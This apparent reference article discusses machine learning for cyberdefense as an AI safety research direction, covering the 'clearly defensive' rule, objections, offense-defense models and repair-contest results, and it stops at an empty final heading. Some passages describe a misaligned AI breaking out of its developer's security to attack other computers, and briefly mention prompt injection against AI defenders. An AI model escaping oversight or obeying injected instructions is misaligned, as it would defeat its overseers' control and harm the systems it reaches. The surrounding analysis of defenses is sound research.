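# Machine learning for cyberdefense as a recommended direction in AI safety research

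## What was recommended, and in which texts

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2021, four ML researchers proposed that people worried about AI safety put some of their effort into building ML systems that keep intruders out of computers and networks and limit the damage when they get in. The researchers were Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. This work is now called ML for cyberdefense. Hendrycks, who went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, repeated the proposal in a forum post, a second paper, a course and a textbook, with changes in wording.

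Several security terms recur in all of these texts. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Fuzzing means feeding a program many unexpected inputs to make it fail, since a crash often points to a flaw. Intrusion detection means watching a computer or network for signs that someone has broken in.

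### Why security counts as AI safety at all

The proposal first appeared in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), as a small part of a broad research agenda. The paper defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. It sorted the open problems into four areas. Robustness research builds models that withstand adversaries and highly unusual conditions. Monitoring research helps operators spot misuse, judge when to trust a prediction, and discover unexpected abilities in a model. Alignment research tries to get models to represent and pursue human values that are hard to write down. Systemic safety research deals with the surroundings in which people build and use AI.

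Research on robustness, monitoring and alignment aims to improve or inspect the model, while systemic safety research applies the model as a tool to its environment. Security belongs in systemic safety because an AI system runs on ordinary computers alongside other software, and a flaw in that software can give an attacker control of the system however carefully its developers trained it. Hendrycks (2023) had room for only one reason for the security research in his plain-language summary of the paper, and he chose the theft of models. The four authors' other example of systemic safety was better decision-making, chiefly through ML forecasts for political leaders and military command centres. They left the list open and suggested that it might also include tools for auditing AI companies.

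*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) presented this as broadening the field. An earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), had covered some of the same problems in robustness and alignment, and Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers. The 2021 paper listed the risks around a model's deployment among its additions.

The areas overlap. Detectors of intruders and of malware (malicious software) already come up under robustness, because an attacker who can fool a detector goes unnoticed, and again under monitoring, as a setting in which existing methods for spotting anomalies need work. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the whole scheme to slices of Swiss cheese, in which every barrier has holes but the next one may stop a hazard that gets through. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer who took the later course wrote that systemic safety did not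 seem like a barrier on its own. Thomas Woodside, who helped to make the course, replied that some kinds of systemic safety are barriers, such as stopping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models.

### The proposed tools

The 2021 paper devotes four paragraphs to security and lists all its proposed tools in one of them. Most of the tools are for detection. ML could detect intruders and impersonators; the study cited on impersonators concerns phishing emails that attackers send from hijacked accounts inside an organisation. Models that learn from very large collections of compiled programs, without human labels, could come to recognise malicious code that has been scrambled to hide its purpose. Other models could learn how a piece of software normally behaves and raise an alarm when it sends data over the network that it should not. Another kind of model might predict the next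 phases of an attack.

Two of the proposals concern code. ML could analyse a program and find its vulnerabilities, and future models could also write the patches. The second proposal was a hope extrapolated from recent progress in models that translate and generate code.

Only for the predictions of attacks did they say how to keep score. They proposed four measures:

- Lead time is how far ahead of the event the warning arrives.
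- Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right.
- Recall is the share of real attacks that the system warned about.
- The last measure is the quality of the explanation that comes with the warning, which should put the threat in context.

Precision and recall trade off against each other, and the tradeoff is severe because attacks are rare. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches all ten has perfect recall. If it also flags one in a thousand of the harmless connections, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision is about 1%. In its discussion of monitoring, the paper notes that people who hear too many false alarms stop responding to them, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. The paper offers no comparable measure for finding vulnerabilities and writing patches, which matters because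 these tools are the closest to offensive use.

### The clearly defensive rule

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that all this work should "focus on techniques that are clearly defensive". Their reason was that attack and defense may eventually have "less of a duality" between them.

Attack and defense in security have traditionally drawn on the same knowledge. Once someone finds a vulnerability, an attacker can write an exploit for it and a defender can write a patch. Defenders therefore routinely attack their own systems, and published research on attacks tends to help them. The sentences just before the rule suggest that this exchange would weaken. Attackers might gain many options that cost them almost nothing, which would give them the kind of advantage that attackers on ML systems already had. Researchers had published many attacks on ML systems without finding dependable defenses. If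 knowing the attack no longer leads to a defense, research on attacks mostly helps attackers, and working directly on defense is a better way to help defenders.

"Duality" could also mean a division between two things, in which case the sentence is a prediction that the line between offensive and defensive tools will blur. The advice would be the same but harder to follow, because fewer tools would be clearly offensive or defensive. The first reading fits the surrounding paragraph better, but the sentence is too compressed to be sure.

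The paper does not indicate which of the tools it lists pass. An intrusion detector passes easily, since it gives an attacker little beyond something to practise against. A program that finds vulnerabilities is a harder case, because its output is the same whether the software's owner or an attacker reads it.

A change between two versions of the paper relates to this difficulty. In version 3, which was in circulation by December 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called the fourth area "External Safety". They wrote that ML could help detect vulnerabilities and also "could help generate unexpected inputs to programs", which is fuzzing, and cited three works in support. The later text renames the area "Systemic Safety" and omits the remark about unexpected inputs and its three references. The rest of the passage on security, including the defensive rule, is the same in both.

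The authors gave no reason for removing fuzzing, and they may have cut it for space or as a matter of taste. Attackers also use fuzzing, but this is a doubtful explanation for the cut, because the later text still recommends finding vulnerabilities, which is just as useful to an attacker, and the cyberdefense lecture in Hendrycks's course covers fuzzing.

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) added an example to the rule, recommending work that others could not easily turn to attack, "such as detectors and not automated pentesters". A pentester, or penetration tester, is someone a system's owner hires to break into it and report the weaknesses. An automated pentester is a program that finds and exploits those weaknesses itself. Only the owner's permission separates this from a real attack, and a copy of the program works equally well without permission. *X-Risk Analysis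 for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave academic readers the same advice in nearly the same words, with "threat detectors" as the example of recommended work.

Both 2022 texts also set narrower goals than the 2021 paper. For advanced work, they mention better intrusion detection, firewall design (firewalls filter the traffic entering and leaving a network) and malware detection. The forum post mentions finding and patching vulnerabilities only as work researchers were already doing. Neither text excludes this work, but their stated goals had shifted towards the tools that most easily satisfy the rule.

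### The ratings of 2022

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* was the fifth post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series on the Effective Altruism Forum. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of an event that destroys humanity or permanently cuts short its prospects. Hendrycks and Woodside explained that the 2021 paper was written for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covered many of the same areas and a few more, and judged them by their relevance to existential risk. It included only problems that researchers could study through experimental ML research while avoiding capabilities externalities, which are unwanted side effects of safety work that make AI more capable in general. Hendrycks and Woodside thought cyberdefense was acceptable in this respect because much of the work is engineering and does not feed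 back into the underlying models.

They gave each of twelve areas up to three dots for importance, for neglectedness (how little attention it gets) and for tractability (how readily research can make progress). The table compares cyberdefense with two better-known areas, honest AI and transparency. Honest AI research aims at models that assert only what they hold to be true, and transparency research tries to make the inner workings of models understandable to people.

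| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML for cyberdefense | 2: powerful systems should stay out of reckless hands, but reckless actors may be able to build their own | 3: a shortage of computing power holds security researchers back | 3: the work applies existing ML and does not necessarily need new fundamental research |
| Honest AI | 3: complete honesty would make deception by models far more difficult | 3: the area is new, though its neglect will probably lessen soon | 2: research is at an early stage, with some first progress |
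| Transparency | 3: people could control models far better if they understood them | 1: it has many funders and a large community | 1: the field has never found a solid line of attack and has missed its own goals |

Cyberdefense is the only one of the twelve areas with three dots for tractability. It is also one of three with fewer than three dots for importance, along with ML for better decision-making and work on making a model's uncertainty easier to interpret. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore recommended security as a problem on which ML researchers could make progress soon, but they considered success there less valuable than success in honesty or transparency. It lacks the third dot for importance because even perfect security for one laboratory's model would not stop a reckless group from training its own.

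The reason given for the neglectedness rating is the weakest of the three. A shortage of computing power explains why security researchers might make slow progress, but it does not show that few people work on the problem. The post itself links to existing research on intrusion detection, malicious code and automatic patching. The 2021 paper claimed more directly that there was very little research on deep learning (ML with large neural networks) for security, but it did so in passing and gave no count.

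### The course and the textbook

Hendrycks next included cyberdefense in a free course for people who already know ML, which he described in a 2022 post, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. The organisers hoped the course would become the default introduction for ML researchers who wanted to do safety work. Its section on systemic safety has a lecture on cyberdefense, which covers intrusion detection, malware detection, automated patching and fuzzing. According to *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the lecture introduces the dangers of cyberattacks, which could compromise ML systems, destroy critical infrastructure and create turmoil between states.

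The organisers described the lecture cautiously, writing that "some have argued" that security is potentially quite important for keeping AI technology away from nefarious or reckless people. Security was also a small part of the course. In the full recording, Hendrycks's *AI Safety*, the lecture takes about 20 minutes out of more than eight and a half hours, compared with 33 minutes for the lecture on cooperation. The announcement describes programming assignments for robustness, monitoring and alignment, but none for systemic safety.

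Hendrycks (2025) makes a larger claim in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, saying that AI, "if applied appropriately", could shift the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attack is compared with defense. He opens with the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, then repeats most of the 2021 list: detecting intruders and impostors, flagging odd network traffic, giving early warning of attacks with an explanation, and patching code automatically. His section on systemic safety does not repeat the rule that research be clearly defensive. In the next section, he warns safety researchers more generally to avoid capabilities externalities and to measure whether their work raises other risks. That warning would cover a vulnerability finder that helps attackers, though he does not apply it to one.

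Systemic safety has changed meaning by this point. In 2021 it meant addressing hazards in an AI system's surroundings that might cause the system to fail or come under the wrong control. Hendrycks now describes it as making societies more robust against harms that AI might cause, without changing the AI models themselves. The new version includes defenses against pandemics and misinformation as well as cyberdefense, and he adds that spending on physical equipment, such as ventilation and protective clothing, could be worth more than any digital tool.

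## The reasons given, the objections and the replies

Hendrycks and his co-authors gave five reasons for using ML for cyberdefense. Hijacking and theft are mainly reasons to protect the companies that build and run powerful AI. Cheap attacks and the danger of war are reasons to protect everybody's computers, and the prospect of an AI that attacks on its own initiative is a reason to do both. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the reasons together made a good case, even if not every one was decisive alone. But the reasons are hard to add up because they support different work. A tool that protects a power company, for example, may do nothing for an AI laboratory.

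### Hijacked and stolen models

In a hijacking, an attacker uses a flaw in the ordinary software around a well-aligned model to change the model's instructions or take over the machinery it controls. The attacker may be a person or another AI, and may cause a catastrophe without meaning to. Hardly anyone disputes that the software has flaws, but it is uncertain how much harm a hijacked system could do. That depends on how capable the system is and what its operator has connected it to. The argument therefore supports better security for AI developers and for anyone who puts an AI system in charge of something important.

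Attackers can also steal a model without tampering with it. Even if a careful developer restricts the use of a powerful model, someone who breaks in and copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards or hastily build on it. In a note for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks wrote that the spread of powerful models through software flaws "may be worse than proliferating nuclear weapons". He did not explain the comparison, but one difference supporting it is that a thief can copy a stolen model indefinitely, whereas every bomb needs its own fissile material.

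Weights are hard to guard because many people and machines handle them. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors. An attacker could get in through any developer's laptop or through the cloud provider's systems. Theft is the narrowest of the five reasons because it supports securing only AI developers and their suppliers. Better intrusion detection at a hospital would not protect the weights, though patching widely used software would help somewhat, because AI companies run many of the same programs as everyone else.

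### Cheap attacks, war and AI attackers

Skilled hackers are scarce, and their scarcity protects most of the people they could attack. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. These organizations have escaped attack partly because hackers had better uses for their time. If AI takes over much of the labour, each attack will cost less, so more of these organizations will be worth attacking, and people who could not hack before will be able to. Attackers will then gain an advantage if the cost of defense does not fall as quickly. This is a reason to improve security everywhere, especially where it is weakest. However, it is doubtful that the cost of defense will fall more slowly, since AI lowers that cost too.

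In the argument from war, a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, and the resulting political turmoil grows into a conflict between great powers. Each side then looks for devastating weapons, including AI weapons, and Hendrycks and Woodside see the existential risk in what the states develop under that pressure. ML defenses would make the initial attack less likely by reducing what a state could gain from it. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who wrote the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* as a guest author, adds that victims often cannot tell who attacked them, which makes a dangerous response more likely. In his view, infrastructure is safe at present mainly because capable states choose not to attack it, and AI may enable groups with less to lose to carry out such attacks.

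The war in Ukraine is a reason to doubt how much cyberattacks matter in war. Many experts expected a sweeping Russian cyber offensive in 2022, but cyberattacks played a relatively modest role, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS explains that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. An AI that supplied the labour would remove much of that limit, so the war in Ukraine is weaker evidence about later wars than it first appears.

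The last reason is that good defenses would slow down a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or alert people to it. Such an AI may have no body, but it can reach other computers. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that cyberattacks would be one of the fastest and most powerful ways for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to influence the world. The developer's security comes first, because the AI would have to get past it before it could attack anyone else.

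One objection is that defenses will not hold against something much cleverer than the people who built them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for relying on defensive technology. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* answered that people facing superintelligence would do best to make sure that whichever AIs are strongest at the time are aligned ones. Newman gives a partial reply in his essay, arguing that a system designed and operated by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not break in. He concedes that a specification can be wrong even when software is mathematically proven to match it, and that attackers can trick or coerce an authorised user. I find a less ambitious reply more persuasive, which is that the first misaligned AI to attempt a break-in may be well short of superintelligent,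 and ordinary defenses could stop it.

### Does security make AI safer?

In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, written for Refine, a 2022 programme for new alignment researchers, the engineer asked how better cyberdefense helps to align AI with human values. AI safety had seemed to the engineer to be about misaligned AI, and hijacking by criminals looked like a different problem, though perhaps also worth worrying about. Woodside answered that if people stole a responsible developer's models and used them irresponsibly, the result could contribute to a misalignment crisis. On this account, cyberdefense protects the value of alignment work that careful people have already done, but does not itself align AI. This is a good reason to secure AI developers, but not to secure anything else.

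Woodside's answer assumes that it matters who holds a powerful model. One of the four criticisms in the 2022 post denies this. Hendrycks and Woodside listed the criticisms so that readers would know them, without necessarily agreeing, and gave no replies. According to this one, cyberdefense is "just realpolitik": AI systems will be about equally safe or unsafe whoever has them, so keeping them out of the wrong hands achieves little. (The post has "unlikely" where the argument needs "likely", evidently a slip.)

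Whether theft raises the risk of an accident depends on how much a developer's care changes the outcome. If nobody can align a superintelligence, or if anybody can, then it doesn't matter who has the model. If alignment is possible but takes time and caution, theft raises the risk, because it gives the model to hasty people and pushes the original developer to hurry. The criticism also doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, since an AI that faithfully follows instructions is more dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to do harm.

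Other critics accept that particular models may need protection but reject general security. They argue that if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to be a large one, so preventing the cyberattacks that might start it does little for humanity's survival. One reply, already part of the argument from war, is that the danger comes from the new weapons states would develop, not from the fighting itself. But this reply works only if every step in a long chain holds. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, expects easier and more devastating attacks on organisations unless major changes come, but considers this far less severe than the existential risk people had worried about. Someone can therefore value general security highly for ordinary reasons but rank it low as protection against extinction.

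Another criticism in the post is that funders should support only exploratory work before making large commitments. This concerns how quickly to fund the research, and advocates of cyberdefense can accept it without conceding much. If the research mostly applies existing ML, as Hendrycks and Woodside believed, small projects should show fairly soon whether it works.

### Would industry do the work anyway?

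Security is a large market, and a company that builds a better intrusion detector can sell it. Safety researchers might therefore do more good by working on problems that nobody pays to solve. This objection is missing from the 2022 list, although it is harder to answer than some of the objections included there. It is clearly right about the largest technology companies. Murphy and Stone note that these firms treat security as critical to their business, run their own research programmes and already invest in speculative AI defenses.

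The usual reply, made by Murphy and Stone and by Newman, is that the market provides less security than society needs, because a company that leaks its customers' data bears only part of the cost and the customers bear the rest. This supports research into new defenses less than it seems to, because trailing-edge firms fail to use the tools that already exist, and a new detector will not protect a firm that never installs it. Newman's remedies include compulsory reporting of security lapses and defenses that cloud companies switch on by default, which are mostly jobs for regulators and engineers.

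The gap is easier to see at AI companies. The career guide 80,000 Hours' *AI security* describes the combination of security skills and AI expertise as relatively rare even there. Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, went looking for neglected problems and recommended four:

- keeping models secret and free of tampering
- controlling who has authorisation to use a model, to prevent misuse
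- verifying securely how people use computing hardware
- using the labour of AIs that their operators do not trust

Chaver works for the funder Coefficient Giving but was giving a personal view based on a fairly shallow investigation. Still, none of the four is a general tool such as a malware detector. The case for safety researchers doing work that industry would neglect is therefore much stronger for protecting AI developers than for protecting everyone. The best remaining argument for general tools is that a defense that arrives a few months early could matter if attackers are improving quickly.

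### Dual use

The remaining criticism in the 2022 post is that cyberdefense research will do good only if funders strongly discourage "gain-of-function" work on attack. The term comes from biology, where it includes experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. The rule that research must be clearly defensive is an attempt to answer this criticism in advance.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues against such a rule. Tools that detect vulnerabilities can list the flaws in a company's software but are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. An AI agent that attacks the company with its permission can show which flaws an intruder would probably use, and can do so at the scale at which AI attackers will operate. Defenders can then repair those flaws first.

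*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) is more critical. Researchers who build such agents usually say that they are preparing defenders, and often add that their prototypes are too weak for criminals to use, but this stops being true as the prototypes improve. Language models can also produce plausible but false vulnerability reports in seconds, which human experts may need hours or days to reject. AI defenders are themselves vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material they read. The paper accepts that defensive AI may restore the balance between attackers and defenders in the long run.

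Much of this disagreement is about who ends up with the tool. An attack agent helps a company that keeps it private, but once someone publishes it, it also helps criminals. The Center for AI Safety essay proposes delaying the release of better bug-finding tools until defenders have applied them to widely used software and users have the patches. Unlike the 2021 rule, which sorts tools by type, Newman's proposal controls who gets them first. It allows vulnerability finders, but it depends on defenders having a head start, which may be short. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a forum post, asks who can guarantee that defensive AI will find every path before an attacker does, or that it will defend everyone.

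### What happens when both sides get better tools

If attackers eventually get the same tools, the argument depends on the offense-defense balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use this phrase for several things, including the damage that attacks do and the relative cost of attacking. It concludes that shifting the balance towards defense is more useful than deciding which side it favours. Shifting it requires knowing which factors affect it.

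*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its example, invaders can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective.

Their model of software deals with zero-days, vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system contains N vulnerabilities. A and D stand for the attacker's and the defender's effort, in units that each yield one expected discovery. The expected number of zero-days is then:

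min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker has is the number of vulnerabilities it finds multiplied by the share of them that the defender has missed. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same vulnerabilities, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. But the number of vulnerabilities is finite, and a defender who keeps searching eventually finds nearly all of them, which leaves the attacker with almost none. More investment by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, and better search tools have the same effect.

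The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which attackers are ahead in the near term and defense may scale better later. Giovanni Vigna, one of its authors, said in the National Academies' announcement, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, that the later stage depends on investment and collaboration. Murphy and Stone's objection to Garfinkel and Dafoe also concerns investment. They argue that defenders reach the favourable stage only if they invest, and that trailing-edge firms do not.

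Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also treats a vulnerability as harmless once the defender has found it. The following illustration, with invented numbers, extends their model to defenders who do not patch everything. Suppose that each side independently finds a share p of N flaws, and that defenders patch a share r of what they find. Attackers find Np flaws. The chance that defenders have found and patched any one of these is rp, so the number attackers can use is:

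Np(1 − rp)

With N = 100, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds (p) | Defenders patch all they find (r = 1) | Defenders patch 80% (r = 0.8) | Defenders patch half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

With complete patching, the number of usable flaws rises and then falls as p increases, which is what Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. Its rate of change with respect to p is N(1 − 2rp), which is positive as long as p is below 1/(2r). If defenders patch at most half (r ≤ 1/2), 1/(2r) is at least 1. Since p cannot exceed 1, better tools on both sides then always leave attackers with more usable flaws.

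If defenders patch more than half of the flaws they find, the number attackers can use eventually falls as both sides' tools improve, but it may stay above its starting level. When defenders patch 80% (r = 0.8), perfect tools leave attackers 20 usable flaws, compared with 9.2 when each side found a tenth of the flaws. From that starting point, defenders would have to patch about 91% of the flaws they found before perfect tools on both sides left them better off.

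If defenders have a head start and find 90% of the flaws while attackers still find 10%, attackers can use only 5.5% of the flaws, even when defenders patch just half of what they find. Once attackers have the same tool, that share rises to 49.5% unless defenders have patched more in the meantime. Delaying a tool's release therefore helps most when defenders can patch quickly.

The illustration assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful, that nobody adds new ones, and that every patch works and reaches users before an attack. It leaves out other defences, such as disconnecting the affected machine. It also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but automated tools may well lead both to the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favours defenders. Incomplete repair still limits the benefit. If both sides find the same 90 flaws, attackers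 can use none of them when r = 1, but 45 when r = 0.5.

Other models do not assume a fixed number of flaws. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), new flaws keep appearing, repair teams have limited capacity, and an overloaded team gets worse at picking out urgent cases. Finding flaws faster is therefore not enough on its own. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds attackers whose numbers can grow for as long as a flaw stays unpatched. In that model, discovery and patching capacity are separate bottlenecks, and defensive AI has to improve both.

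There are good reasons to expect repair to lag behind the discovery of flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI makes finding flaws cheaper for defenders but does not add people to check reports and ship patches, especially in open-source projects. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching often takes more testing and a broader understanding of the program. Customers also delay updates that might break their systems. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a set of mathematical models from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests that better discovery could help attackers more than defenders, and that deploying patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of exploits or patches.

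Deployment depends partly on policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access to models, research funding and deployment standards among the choices that will shape the balance between attackers and defenders. Unlike attackers, defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt without standard ways to check their quality.

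## Controlled tests of defensive tools

Most of the tools proposed in 2021 are either detectors, which watch for intruders, or systems that find and repair flaws in code. Detectors better fit the rule that tools should be clearly defensive, but repair systems have done better in tests.

### Detectors and rare attacks

Older types of detector compare each network event with signatures, patterns known from earlier attacks, so they tend to miss new attacks. An ML detector can instead learn what is normal from records of ordinary activity, such as which accounts log in to which machines, at what hours, and how much data each program sends. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from those records, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An accountant's laptop that opens an engineering database at 3 a.m. would score high, but so would an engineer's laptop on the night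 of an emergency repair. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more intruders but also raises more false alarms.

Because attacks are rare, most alarms are false alarms about engineers. The detector in the earlier example flagged one harmless connection in a thousand, and the problem is worse for a less selective one. Suppose that 20 of an organisation's million daily events belong to attacks, and that its detector catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless events. It raises about 20 true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so its precision is about 0.2%, or one real alarm in 500. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the organisation needs more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Catching the last 1% of attack events would barely change these figures. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 2 in every 100,000 harmless events, 500 times fewer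 than it does now.

Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that organisations rarely used ML detectors, despite extensive academic research. They argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks ML does well. One difference is that errors do more harm in attack detection. A shop loses little when it recommends the wrong book, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, scored detectors by how many attacks they caught while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. The test used a simulated company with about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack.

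| Detector | Attacks caught at its normal setting | False alarms a day at that setting | Attacks caught within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Learned normal behavior | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Combined signals | 71% | 19 | 71% |

The combined detector adds up weak signals about linked people, devices and programs, and gives less weight to frequent signals. Canale also had a language model review alarms. The model removed 90% of the false ones but dismissed 31–44% of the attacks it reviewed. A complete system, in which fixed rules limited what the model could dismiss, caught 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day. It caught only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had held back from tuning. The simulation also made detection easier by recording every relevant log. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors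 found the staged intruders within the limit only once.

Other tests of language models support the same conclusion. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on activity logs from computers that researchers had deliberately attacked. In some of the logs, only about 1 event in 25,000 was malicious. On an easier set of logs, the models' average precision was 84% for one group of machines and 78% for another. On a noisier set, the corresponding figures were 24% and 7%. Even these results overstate how well the models would perform in practice, because Sun and colleagues cut each log to a window around a known attack, whereas a working detector spends most of its time on logs that contain no attack.

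A single accuracy score can hide a large difference in false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested whether models could find malicious employees in synthetic company records. Two models tied at 0.80 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but in the first round of screening one wrongly flagged 2% of innocent behavior and the other 81%.

Language models do much better when someone tells them what to investigate. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) asked models 31 questions about two recorded break-ins, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the points. Most questions came with findings from earlier in the case. The questions had also been public for years, and some models could answer a substantial share without opening the logs. By contrast, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a test in which leading models, given no hints, failed badly at finding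 malicious events in raw Windows logs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, was the largest contest for repair systems. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered. In the 2024 semifinal, their systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Seven teams reached the final, held in August 2025.

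Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give the fullest account of the final. They include members of the winning team and organisers of the contest, so they had unusually good access to the data but a stake in the result. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that language models could not just recall the fixes. Each task covered either a whole program or only a recent change to it. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, and the systems ran for about 143 hours.

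A system could earn points in four ways:

- An input that makes the program crash or misbehave, which proves the flaw exists, earned up to 2 points.
- A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working earned up to 6.
- A correct verdict on whether someone else's bug report is genuine earned up to 1.
- A bundle linking the findings about one flaw earned up to 7, and a wrong link could cost as much.

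Late submissions, except bundles, earned as little as half the points. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy, but a team that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6% of its score on that task.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal rates were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later put that number at 25, of which the systems patched 12.

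DARPA reported an average time of 45 minutes to submit a patch and an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 is the cost per successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on a bug report, not just per patch. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. A single user would pay less per flaw, because the total includes spending by seven teams working on the same flaws.

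Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech and its partners, won with 393 points, ahead of the security firms Trail of Bits (219) and Theori (211). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stalled partway through, probably because one program filled about a terabyte of disk space when compiled.

Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find or fix. In later laboratory tests, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly patched 33. Language models helped most with flaws that random inputs rarely reach, such as those behind a strict file format. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed.

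The finalists released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA offered them another $1.4 million to use the systems on important real programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000 of that. Theori now sells its system, while Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source packages.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

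The usual automatic check applies a patch, runs the program's own tests and replays the input that caused the crash. A patch can pass this check by hiding the crash without fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues reviewed passing patches by hand and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of a simpler agent's were wrong, compared with 16–21% for the two top-placed finalists. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model criticise the patch.

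Newer models have correctly fixed more flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of models and coding tools. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 flaws (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for the 2025 version of Claude Code, but about a fifth of its patches that passed the tests were still wrong. Reviewers found 145 wrong patches across all ten combinations. The most common fault was changing what the program normally does, followed by treating the symptom instead of the cause.

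In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test of AI agents' ability to patch software flaws. They had found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark closely matched the developers' published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorized them. So they moved 213 old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They also picked flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes. A patch had to stop many variants of the crashing input, and the patched program had to give the same output as a correctly repaired one on harmless inputs.

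| System | Stops the original crash | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 57% |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92% | 48% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72% | 43% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 47% | 30% |

The three contest systems did worse than the general coding agents, even though they ran on the same 2026 models. The flaws were deliberately harder than average, so 59% probably understates how well these agents repair ordinary ones. But checking only for the original crash inflated success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average, which is a reason to distrust high scores based on that check alone.

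### The same AI in attack and defense

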